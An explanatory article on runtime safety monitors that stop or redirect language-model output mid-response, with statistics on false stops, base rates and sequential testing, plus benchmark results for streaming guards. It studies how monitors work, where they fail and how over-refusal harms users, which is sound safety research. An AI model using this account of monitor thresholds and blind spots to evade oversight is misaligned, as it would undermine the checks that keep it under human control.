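# What safety monitors that stop an AI model mid-response cost in lost capability

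## How safety systems act while a model is writing

A runtime safety monitor is software that checks a large language model during use and intervenes when the model seems to be producing something dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic run such monitors on their most capable models, chiefly to keep them from helping anyone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Some monitors act on the request, before the model starts writing. Others act partway through the answer by ending it, holding it back, handing the work to a weaker model, or altering the computation that produces the words. All of them sometimes intervene on harmless requests, and the user then gets less than the model could have given. How much less depends on the kind of intervention, and the differences come from the way a language model produces text.

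### One token at a time

A language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Given the user's request $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the text that the model reads at the next step. A response of $T$ tokens, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, takes $T$ rounds of this loop. In the usual form of the loop, written tokens are not changed, and later tokens depend on them.

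Each round takes a fraction of a second, but a long answer can need a thousand or more rounds. Most chat products therefore stream the response, showing it token by token while the model is still producing the rest.

A safety check that runs at step $t$ has to judge an incomplete response, because only the first $t$ tokens exist. If the check stops generation, the rest is never written, so there is no finished answer for a reviewer to release later.

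### Where a check can go

Developers can add the earliest safeguard during training, by teaching the model itself to decline certain requests. The model writes these refusals as ordinary text, using the same loop as for any other answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes them from classifier refusals, which reach the programmer's software as a special stop signal.

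A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". A classifier placed in front of the large model scores only the request. This takes little compute because the large model doesn't have to run, but the harm, if any, would be in the response, which the classifier can't see. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmful prompts lead to harmful responses. The study gave about 6,000 prompts to seven freely downloadable models and labelled the 41,944 resulting exchanges by whether the response went along with a malicious request. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% of prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. When four of the classifiers trained for the study saw only the prompt, fewer than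 half of the exchanges they would have blocked before any output were harmful. When they could see the full response, between 58% and 64% of the exchanges they flagged were harmful. These results somewhat overstate what users lose, because the data also counts a polite refusal as a safe response, and users lose little when a refusal is blocked.

A check on the finished response has the most information, but by then the user has either waited for the whole text or already read it.

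Between those two sits the streaming classifier, which scores an unfinished response and can trigger an intervention before the end. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the standard formal description. At each step the guard takes in the request, the tokens so far and the newest token, and returns a pair:

$$(r_t, a_t) = f(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is a judgement, safe or unsafe, and $a_t$ is an action, continue or block. The first "unsafe" ends the response. Instead of the text, some guards read the large model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each new token. In *PGuard* (2026), one such guard, the same pass that predicts the next token also yields a risk score for the text so far, and the operator chooses whether a flagged response is reported, interrupted or redirected.

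Partial responses are hard to judge because the openings of a dangerous answer and a lecture on the same subject share most of their vocabulary. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard that intervenes early may cut off legitimate educational answers, while one that waits for certainty may let the operational details through.

### One harmless question under each system

Suppose a nursing student asks how manufacturers weaken a virus for a live vaccine. This is a textbook question, but it is close to the kind that safety systems restrict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as the obvious example of overlap between good and dangerous research, because making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

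Without a safety system, the student might get a 600-token answer explaining that manufacturers grow the virus for many generations in cells it is poorly adapted to, where it picks up mutations that weaken it in humans. Manufacturers then test that the virus stays weak, and people with impaired immune systems should usually not receive it. The student and the question are invented, but what happens to them below follows the documented behaviour of real products wherever documentation exists.

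A model trained to refuse gives the student a sentence or two saying that it cannot help with modifying viruses. This is a missing answer and, because the request was harmless, also an over-refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to training that teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright. They argue that this suits biology badly because a model can often answer requests like the student's safely at a general level. They propose training on the safety of the output instead. A model trained that way could give the student a general account and leave out laboratory procedure.

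Refusals of this sort have become much rarer, at least in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on benign biology requests for models with no monitor attached. GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided over-refusal 69.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 Thinking 91.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.9%. So a recent model without a monitor would very probably answer the student. But OpenAI runs the same model behind monitors that restrict some biology more tightly than the model's training does.

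A stopping classifier can block the student's question even when the model is willing to answer it. If the classifier fires on the request, the student sees only whatever notice the product displays. If it fires later, in a mid-stream stop, the student gets a truncated answer, such as "Manufacturers usually weaken a virus by growing it for many generations in". Both are false stops, meaning stops applied to a request that the policy meant to allow. A truncated answer can be worse than no answer because writers tend to put their warnings last. In this example, the student loses the part about impaired immune systems. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, another guide for programmers, advises them to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. A product that follows this advice removes the truncated answer, perhaps after the student has read half of it.

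A gentler design pauses the response while a second system checks it. On GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, classifiers watch the model's activations in higher-risk uses and pause the stream when the patterns suggest harmful content may be coming. A separate check then either blocks the response or lets it resume. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. If the vaccine answer passes, the student still receives all of it, only later. If it fails, the student sees "This content can't be shown". The notice can also come with an offer to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable and does not go through this extra check.

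That offer is a voluntary version of fallback, in which a flagged request passes to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic makes fallback automatic. When the company released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model, which would almost certainly have affected the student. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says such a user sees a notice of the switch, then an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. For this question the answer may be hardly any weaker, since explaining live vaccines doesn't take a frontier model, but the loss grows with the difficulty of the work and depends on which model takes over. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback at launch; for biology it is now the newer Opus 5.

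After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model, so the student's next question, even one about shift schedules, goes there too unless the student switches back. Switching back can trigger the same safeguard again because the vaccine question is still part of the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so an uploaded virology handout could trigger a fallback on a message that never mentions viruses. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

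In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced fallbacks on biology by about 85% in its own testing. The company did not separate requests blocked before any output from answers stopped midway. It said educational questions were among those that benefited most, so the student would now be more likely to get an answer. But Anthropic still intentionally blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as what it calls a safety margin.

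When software built on Claude falls back to a weaker model in the middle of a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the partial text, so the student receives one answer written by two models. If the request was not a streaming one, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts again. A fallback before any output also adds delay, because the user waits through the declined attempt. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model, with no marker in the response content to show the handoff. A data field in the response still identifies the model that wrote it, but if the programmer doesn't display that field, the student gets a complete, fluent answer from a weaker model than the one they believe they are using.

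Activation steering can have the same effect without ending the response. The system changes the model's internal activations during generation to shift its behaviour, for instance away from hazardous detail. This is the "change of course" that an operator can attach to a flag in *PGuard*. The student would see an answer with a normal beginning and end. If the change is mild, the explanation of how the virus loses its strength might be vague or wrong, with nothing in the text to show that the system had intervened. Too strong a change can make the text repetitive or incoherent, though the student will at least notice the problem.

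A kill switch is the least selective of these controls. It immediately stops a model's output, or a whole job, without judging each token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar control for the company's internal use of the model, where monitors looking for misbehaviour page staff who can stop workloads. A question about vaccines would not trigger this, but if someone stopped the job serving the student, the answer would end partway through, even if it was harmless.

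### Showing text at once or holding it back

Developers who check a model's output must decide whether users see it before or after the checks finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, written for programmers who add their own checks, describes both options. By default, no text appears until all checks finish. With streaming switched on, text appears immediately while the checks run, so violating content "may briefly appear" before a check catches it. Each product's developers decide what happens to that content afterwards. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* tells developers to stop the generation and then revoke or replace what the user has already seen. After a false stop, this removes harmless sentences from the screen while someone is reading them.

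Many systems check text in chunks, and the chunk size determines the delay. NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrail software gives one sample configuration that checks 300 tokens before releasing them and another that releases text first and checks it 50 tokens at a time. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a user of the first configuration waits six seconds, plus checking time, before seeing any text, and receives a 600-token answer in two blocks. With the second configuration, text appears immediately, but the system detects a violation about a second after it begins to appear, plus checking time, when the user has already received it.

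Checking longer chunks can benefit harmless users, because the monitor has more context for each decision. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that the default mode, which scans chunks before releasing them, is more accurate but adds some latency. *SentGuard* (2026) similarly argues that judging token by token leads to unstable decisions because the monitor sees only fragments of meaning. Its guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next and releases only sentences that have passed. In tests it caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases on which a monitor fires) of 7.41%. That rate covers checks on the response, not blocks before output. It is also a poor guide to how often the guard would interrupt ordinary conversation, because it comes from safety benchmarks, at least one of which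 consists largely of harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

The two approaches also differ in whom they affect. Holding text back delays every response, including the great majority that no classifier would have flagged. Immediate streaming avoids this delay and disrupts only the few users whose text the system withdraws. As a compromise, Mishra and colleagues suggest holding only the first tokens until the first check, which limits the delay to the start of the answer. OpenAI's compromise is to pause GPT-5.6 only when its activations look suspicious, so most users should never encounter a pause.

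The exception is a user whose recent requests have drawn many flags. OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on every request that user sends to Sol or Terra, whatever its subject. For example, if automated systems wrongly flagged many of a student's virology revision questions, the student's request for help with a cover letter could be slow too.

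## How small error rates add up over a long response

*Kelp* (2025), which proposes a streaming classifier, points out that one false positive is enough to halt a harmless answer, because such a classifier judges the same response many times. A monitor can therefore classify almost every token correctly and still interrupt a noticeable share of long responses.

Suppose a monitor checks a harmless response $T$ times and wrongly fires at each check with probability $p$. The response passes any one check with probability $1-p$. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one token makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, it passes all $T$ checks with probability $(1-p)^T$. The chance of at least one false stop is therefore

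$$P(\text{false stop}) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

which is close to $pT$ as long as that product is small.

If $p = 0.00001$, or one error per 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has about a 0.5% chance of a false stop, and a 20,000-token response has about an 18% chance. Reducing the chance for the longer response to 0.1% would require an error rate of one in 20 million tokens. These figures are for stops made mid-response, whereas a check on the request happens only once, regardless of the answer's length.

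### When errors cluster

A real monitor's errors are correlated. At token 301 it reads the same text it read at token 300 plus one more token, so if it misjudged the text at token 300, it will probably do so again at token 301. For a given per-token error rate, this clustering makes a false stop less likely. Suppose the monitor still misjudges one token in 100,000, but its errors come in runs of 50. A run then starts once in 5 million tokens, and the chance of a false stop in a 20,000-token response falls from 18% to about 0.4%. In general, if the per-token error rate is $p$, the chance of a false stop in a $T$-token response can lie anywhere between $p$, if the errors fill entire responses, and $pT$, if no response has more than one error.

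The effect of length also depends on what causes the errors. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that an early version of its guard was mostly judging the prompt. The guard handled only 13.9% of matched pairs correctly, where each pair was a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Its prompt-driven errors came at or near the first token, whether the response was a refusal, a textbook explanation or something harmful, so a longer answer adds almost nothing to that risk. But stray words can also trigger guards, such as "crack" for a pastry or "shoot" in photography, and each extra paragraph makes that kind of error more likely.

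*SentGuard* provides some evidence on length. Its tests counted a harmless response as a false positive if a guard flagged it at any point. Two existing guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen and WildGuard-7B, wrongly flagged 5.2% and 5.7% of harmless responses on XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. On a set that included models' long reasoning as well as their answers, both rates were about 45%. These figures cover only flags on the response, not blocks before output. The whole increase can't be attributed to length, because the content differs too, and the rate for GPT-5.5, used as a guard in the same tests, fell from 11.7% to 7.4%.

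### Setting the threshold on whole responses

The rate of false stops depends on how errors cluster as well as on the per-token error rate, so developers have to measure it on whole responses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

A monitor with a fixed threshold stops a response exactly when the highest score anywhere in that response crosses the threshold. Developers can therefore collect harmless responses, let each run to its end, record its highest score, and pick a threshold that only a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of those maxima exceed. The maxima already reflect any clustering in the errors. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this procedure with a margin for sampling error. Strict targets require a lot of data. Under the paper's formula,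 a developer who wants 95% confidence that no more than 0.05% of harmless responses will trigger a stop needs at least about 6,000 harmless responses.

Those responses must also resemble the ones the monitor will check in use. A threshold fitted to 500-token chats may not hold for 20,000-token coding jobs. Even switching to another chat dataset can change how often a monitor flags messages. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The monitors were checking prompts, so these figures describe blocks before any output.

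### Requests, sessions and tasks

A monitor with a false stop rate of 0.05% per request wrongly stops one harmless request in 2,000. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless requests in a session has a $1 - 0.9995^{100}$, or about 4.9%, chance of at least one false stop. For an automated task that calls the model 1,000 times, the chance is about 39%. The calculation is the same whether the monitor blocks requests before output or stops answers midway, because the rate is per request, not per token. This example illustrates how an error rate changes when it is measured per session or per task instead of per request, and does not explain any company's published numbers.

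Clustering matters here too, and the average hides it. If all the false stops fall on the 1% of sessions that deal with virology, at a rate of 5% per request, the overall rate is still 0.05%. Only about 1% of sessions then contain a false stop, which looks much better than the 4.9% for evenly spread false stops, but a virologist who sends 100 requests has a 99.4% chance of running into at least one.

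### Why most stops can be wrong

How often a stop is correct depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 95% of harmful requests (its recall), and its false positive rate is 0.05%. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor stops 95 of them. It also stops 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Only 95 of the roughly 5,100 stops, or just under 2%, are correct.

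In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of stops that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, meant to suit a narrow policy such as one against biological weapons. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a much broader definition of malice and puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic. At that rate, the same monitor would be right in over 99% of its stops.

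Tests of monitors tend to hide this problem because they contain far more harm than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector trained for the study did respectably on the usual measure, ranking a hijacked session as more suspicious than an ordinary one 87.9% of the time. Yet if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of easy and difficult harmless sessions. The detector scored finished sessions, so its alerts were meant for a human analyst, but the same calculation applies to a monitor that stops a response partway through.

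The rarity of harm also explains why people can confuse the flag rate with the false positive rate and usually get away with it. The flag rate counts correct and incorrect flags together, as a share of all traffic:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

When $\pi$ is much smaller than $f$, the first term contributes little. In the example above, the flag rate is 0.051% and the false positive rate is 0.050%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the flag rate would be about 0.145%, nearly three times the false positive rate.

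At least one published paper confuses the flag rate with the false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05%, defined as the proportion of queries refused. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, repeats the figure as the share of *harmless* queries refused. The two rates are nearly equal if harmful queries are very rare, and a low flag rate does imply a low false positive rate, because correct flags can only add to the total. But a flag rate doesn't show how many of the stops were correct.

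A wrong stop may still be a close call. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models to estimate how much content breaks a policy, also finds that with 0.1% of items in violation and a 0.1% false positive rate, about half of the apparent violations are false. When experts reviewed the false ones, they mostly found borderline material. If monitors on chatbots behave similarly, the 5,000 false stops in the example would fall mainly on people like the nursing student with a question about vaccines, and rarely on someone asking for help with a cover letter.

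### Stopping early or stopping correctly

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows that stopping harmful answers early can mean stopping many harmless ones too. Na's guard rechecks an answer after every sentence. At a threshold chosen for early interception, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, typically only 7% of the way in, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na recommends a stricter threshold where false positives matter more.

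The crudest remedy is to require several suspicious tokens before stopping. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes waiting for $k$ of them and letting the operator choose $k$. If errors were independent and $p = 0.00001$, requiring two in a row would cut the chance of a false stop in 20,000 tokens from 18% to about 0.0002%. But errors come in runs, so the real gain is much smaller. A rule that requires a long run also can't catch a harmful answer that is only a few tokens long. For that reason, *HaloGuard 2.0* stops either on one token with a score of at least 0.975 or on two consecutive tokens that both score at least 0.70.

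Statisticians have a more principled answer, called sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories. An inspector who tests items one at a time wants to reject a bad batch as soon as possible without rejecting too many good ones. Wald's test keeps a running ratio of how probable the observations so far would be under each explanation. For a safety monitor, that would be

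$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The test ends with "harmful" if the ratio rises above an upper boundary and "harmless" if it falls below a lower one. The boundaries depend on how often the test is allowed to stop a harmless response or miss a harmful one. If those rates are 0.05% and 5%, the upper boundary is about 1,900. If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. But a text monitor can't really stop checking at the lower boundary, because a response that has looked harmless for 900 tokens can turn harmful in the next sentence.

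That leaves a test with only an upper boundary and no fixed end, which seems to bring back the original problem of errors piling up over $T$ checks. Ville's inequality, from 1939, solves it. If a response is harmless, $M_t$ starts at 1 and does not grow on average, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. Ville proved that a quantity of this kind has at most a probability $\alpha$ of *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$:

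$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t \mid \text{harmless}) \le \alpha$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever holding 2,000 dollars, however long the game lasts. So a monitor that stops only when $M_t$ reaches 2,000 will wrongly stop at most 0.05% of harmless responses, whatever their length and even if its errors are not independent. A higher threshold also delays the stop on harmful responses. If each sentence of a harmful response doubles $M_t$, the monitor needs 11 sentences to reach 2,000, but only 5 to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on false stops.

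Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to look for hidden watermarks in text, with a guarantee that holds whenever the test stops. The main difficulty for monitors is that nobody knows the two probabilities in $M_t$. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from examples, to detect agents that are heading for a wrong answer (not a harmful one). Ville's guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated, and on one set of questions, a variant that took its boundary directly from Ville's inequality had a false alarm rate of 41%, above the permitted 40%. When the researchers used the estimated ratio but set the boundary from its maxima in successful runs, false alarms fell to 31% and the monitor still caught 78% of failures.

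Schirmer and colleagues compared those methods with a plain fixed threshold calibrated on whole sequences, using data that included two sets of harmful conversations. Every method kept false alarms within its limit on the harmful conversations. On mathematics problems, the version using Ville's boundary exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models tested. The plain threshold also raised alarms earlier, which seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found their own method faster than simple thresholds. This may be partly because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also caught harder cases late would look slower.

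None of this makes a weak score informative. When Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, supplied the scores, the monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in one of the conversation datasets. The experiments also allowed false alarm rates of 5% or more, which is at least a hundred times the 0.05% used in the examples here and far above what a popular product would need. Guarantees about scores also don't guarantee outcomes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which presents a method for stopping a model's reasoning once the model seems to have settled on an answer, notes that its bound limits false alarms in the signal but not the probability of a wrong answer.

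The guarantee is harder to maintain over long sessions. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) restarts its test whenever the character of the text changes and gives the $j$-th segment a share $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the total error allowance, where $\pi$ here is the usual 3.14. The shares add up to one, so the overall limit holds. But the tenth segment gets about 0.6% of the allowance, so the test needs far stronger evidence before it can stop there. A safety monitor that used the same scheme over a session would react more and more slowly.

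### What a false stop costs

The probability of a false stop is only half of the calculation. The expected cost, given that one happens, is the sum of three averages:

$$E[\text{cost} \mid \text{false stop}] = E[W] + E[R] + E[Q]$$

The total loss from a false stop is $W + R + Q$, where $W$ is the work discarded, $R$ is the effort of trying again, and $Q$ is the loss in quality if the final answer is worse than the original would have been. Multiplying this sum by the probability of a false stop gives the expected loss per harmless response.

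A block before any output makes $W$ almost zero. For mid-stream stops, both $W$ and the probability of a stop grow with length, so the expected waste grows roughly with the square of the length. If errors are independent and the overall risk is low, a stop falls on average about halfway through, so the expected number of discarded tokens is about $pT \times T/2$. At one error per 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer loses 1.2 tokens on average, while a 20,000-token response, which is 40 times longer, loses about 1,750, or about 1,400 times as many.

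The loss from retrying depends on why the monitor fired. If the cause was a stray word, a second attempt will probably avoid it, and $R$ amounts to generating one more response. If the monitor was reacting to the prompt, it will most likely fire again, so the user has to rephrase, give up or accept a weaker model. In the last two cases the loss falls under $Q$ instead of $R$, and it can be as large as the entire value of the answer.

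Sadhuka and colleagues come close to measuring this when there is no retry. On a set of mathematics problems, a model got 57% right without their monitor. When the monitor could end attempts early, the model used 16% fewer tokens but got only 49% right. Stopping an attempt that would have failed anyway doesn't lower accuracy, so the whole drop, 14% of the correct answers, came from false stops, where the monitor ended attempts that would have succeeded.

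In the base-rate example, the monitor makes about 53 false stops for each correct one, so by this reckoning it is worth having if the average harm prevented by a correct stop is more than 53 times the harm done by a false stop. That condition is easy to meet for a biological weapon but much harder for mildly offensive text, particularly if each false stop destroys an hour of an agent's work.

### What over-refusal tests leave out

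The standard way to check whether safety measures hurt harmless users is to run a set of prompts like those in XSTest. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale. Both measure how often a system refuses harmless prompts that look unsafe. This is a good test of whether a model or request classifier reacts to words like "kill" regardless of their meaning, but like other safety benchmarks, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused.

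The omissions are more serious for mid-stream stops. A refusal score counts one decision per prompt, so it doesn't measure how risk builds up over a long answer or a session of 100 requests. Researchers have partly adapted the tests. XSTest-Response labels the answers to XSTest's prompts, which lets developers score monitors that read output. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) feeds responses to its guard one token at a time and includes harmless ones that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. The streaming false positive rate in *SentGuard*, which counts a wrong flag at any point, is closer still to what a user would experience.

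Ordinary work needs a separate test. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) has models answer everyday mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. It reports false positives separately for the request and the response, which distinguishes blocks before output from stops during it. But a flag on the third token of an answer would count the same as a flag on token 19,000 of a coding job, although the second throws away several thousand times as much work. To capture that difference, a test would have to run long harmless tasks to completion and record the position of the first flag in each.

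## Experiments with monitors that read a response as it is written

Most safety classifiers learn from finished responses. A developer who wants to stop answers midway can run such a classifier repeatedly on the growing text, but it will flag many more harmless answers. *From Judgment to Interference* measures the increase using classifiers of three sizes, trained on finished responses and then run token by token. It also reports results for the Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained at each size specifically for unfinished text. The table gives the share of harmless responses that each version flagged.

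| Size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, finished responses | Ordinary classifier, unfinished responses | Streaming Content Monitor, unfinished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The last two columns cover responses stopped partway through, and none of the figures covers responses blocked before any output. The ordinary classifiers did badly on unfinished text, even though the researchers set each one to stop a response only after several suspicious tokens, using the number that worked best on separate data.

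Part of the increase comes from the number of checks and the rest from the missing text. An answer about poaching may begin with how poachers work and end with how rangers catch them. A classifier trained on whole answers has learned to weigh the two parts together, but it has not been trained to judge the first part alone.

*SentGuard* allows a comparison on a single set of responses. It reports results as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall:

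$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 95.4% on finished responses that included long reasoning. The set had 517 harmful and 683 harmless responses, so at that score WildGuard wrongly flagged at most about 50 harmless responses, or 7% of them. When it checked the same set after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless responses at some point. For Llama Guard 3, the share of harmless responses flagged rose from at most 14% on finished responses to 59% with checks after every sentence.

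The early part of a response contains most of the information a classifier needs. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on finished responses and tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each response. On a measure of how well they ranked harmful responses above harmless ones, the classifiers scored roughly 85–95% as high with 30% of the text as they did with finished responses. The threshold for flagging a response is therefore more likely to be a problem than the ranking. One of the five, a version of Llama Guard, flagged almost every exchange when it had no response to read and still used the threshold chosen for finished ones.

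Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, isolated the effect of training labels. They set the threshold of their monitor, ToRA, to wrongly flag at most 5% of a set of harmless responses. When trained only on labels for the last token of each text, ToRA caught 19.9% of harmful responses during streaming. After they added labels at 128 points within each response, it caught 83.5%. Both versions had an F1 of about 81.5% on finished responses, so that score alone would not have shown the difference.

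### Labelling the tokens

To train the Streaming Content Monitor, its developers built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts with responses, 44% of them harmful. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. This is crude, because it labels "kitchen" as harmful in a sentence about making poison in a kitchen. To compensate, the monitor also learns from a label for the whole response, and its training penalises it for classifying a response as harmful without classifying any of the response's tokens as harmful.

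In use, the monitor gives the $j$-th token a score $c_j$ and ends the response at token $i$ once at least $k$ tokens have reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

The suspicious tokens don't have to be consecutive, so the count can only rise, and a long harmless answer has more chances to reach $k$ through scattered errors. Given the proportions of harmful and harmless responses in FineHarm, the reported precision and recall imply that the monitor stopped about 15% of harmless responses at $k=1$ and about 1.5% at the highest values of $k$. Over the same range, the share of harmful responses it caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

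The main result is a macro F1 above 0.95 after the monitor has read 18% of the tokens on average. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting harmful responses and one for recognising harmless ones. The 18% is the average for harmful responses that the monitor stopped. It has to read a harmless response to the end before it can count as correctly passed.

Those scores correspond to false stops on 2.1–3.9% of harmless responses, as shown in the table. The 7-billion-parameter version stops about one harmless response in 44. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, only about 4% of its stops would be correct. Results may be worse for longer work, because the harmless responses in FineHarm average about 216 words, roughly half the length of the harmful ones.

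F1 can also be higher for the version that is worse for ordinary users. Without the penalty for inconsistent labels, the largest monitor stopped only 0.7% of harmless responses, a third as many as with it, but caught 92.4% of harmful ones instead of 97.2%. Its macro F1 was 96.1%, against 97.5% with the penalty, so the version with three times as many false stops scored better. That ranking is reasonable when 44% of responses are harmful, but probably not for a general chatbot.

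Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on more carefully made labels. It is a separate language model that rates each token as safe, controversial or unsafe as the response is written. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers located the start of the harm in each training response. Several language models continued the text from every token. A token marked the start if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model, shown only the text so far, also judged it unsafe. The second test helps avoid marking harmless text, because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening.

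The streaming version stops a response only after flagging two tokens in a row. With that rule, it scored about two points of F1 below a related version that reads finished responses. The Qwen Team also tested it on 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, and its first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. On responses that included the model's reasoning, it detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

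*SentGuard* provides better evidence about harmless responses. It tested both versions of the monitor at the 8-billion-parameter size. When checking after each sentence, the version built for finished responses flagged 18.5% of harmless responses, averaged over five sets, while the streaming version flagged 9.3%. On the set with long reasoning, the rates were 45.4% for the first version and 12.6% for the streaming version. Training on partial text therefore prevented many of these false alarms, but the streaming version still flagged about one harmless response in eleven on average.

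### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Qwen3Guard-Stream looks for the point where a text has already become harmful. StreamGuard, the monitor presented in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates where the text is heading. For a request $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{\le t}$, its target score is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\mathcal{O}(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\big]$$

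Here $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation drawn from the distribution $q$, the double bar joins it to the existing text, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge's harm score for the completed response, between 0 and 1. The formula gives the expected harm score across likely continuations.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the developers sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four language models. Another guard scored them, and the mean score became the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learned to predict this number from the partial text, so it doesn't have to generate any continuations when it monitors a response. The developers give the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but would in most continuations.

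Forecasting risks stopping harmless answers, because the score reflects what other models tend to write after a similar opening, which may not be what this model is about to write. The monitor could stop an answer that opens like a recipe for something dangerous before the answer turns into a warning. But a neutral opening such as "The" gets a low score even if the response in the training data later became harmful, which should prevent some needless stops.

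In tests, the two designs wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless responses as they were being written. On the harmless responses to XSTest's prompts, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had a false positive rate of 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard had a rate of 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

StreamGuard caught more harm, flagging 92.6% of the Qwen Team's 813 harmful responses before the end of the marked sentence and missing 4.9% altogether, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for the other monitor. But this set contains no harmless responses, so a monitor that stopped every answer at the first token would score perfectly. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late.

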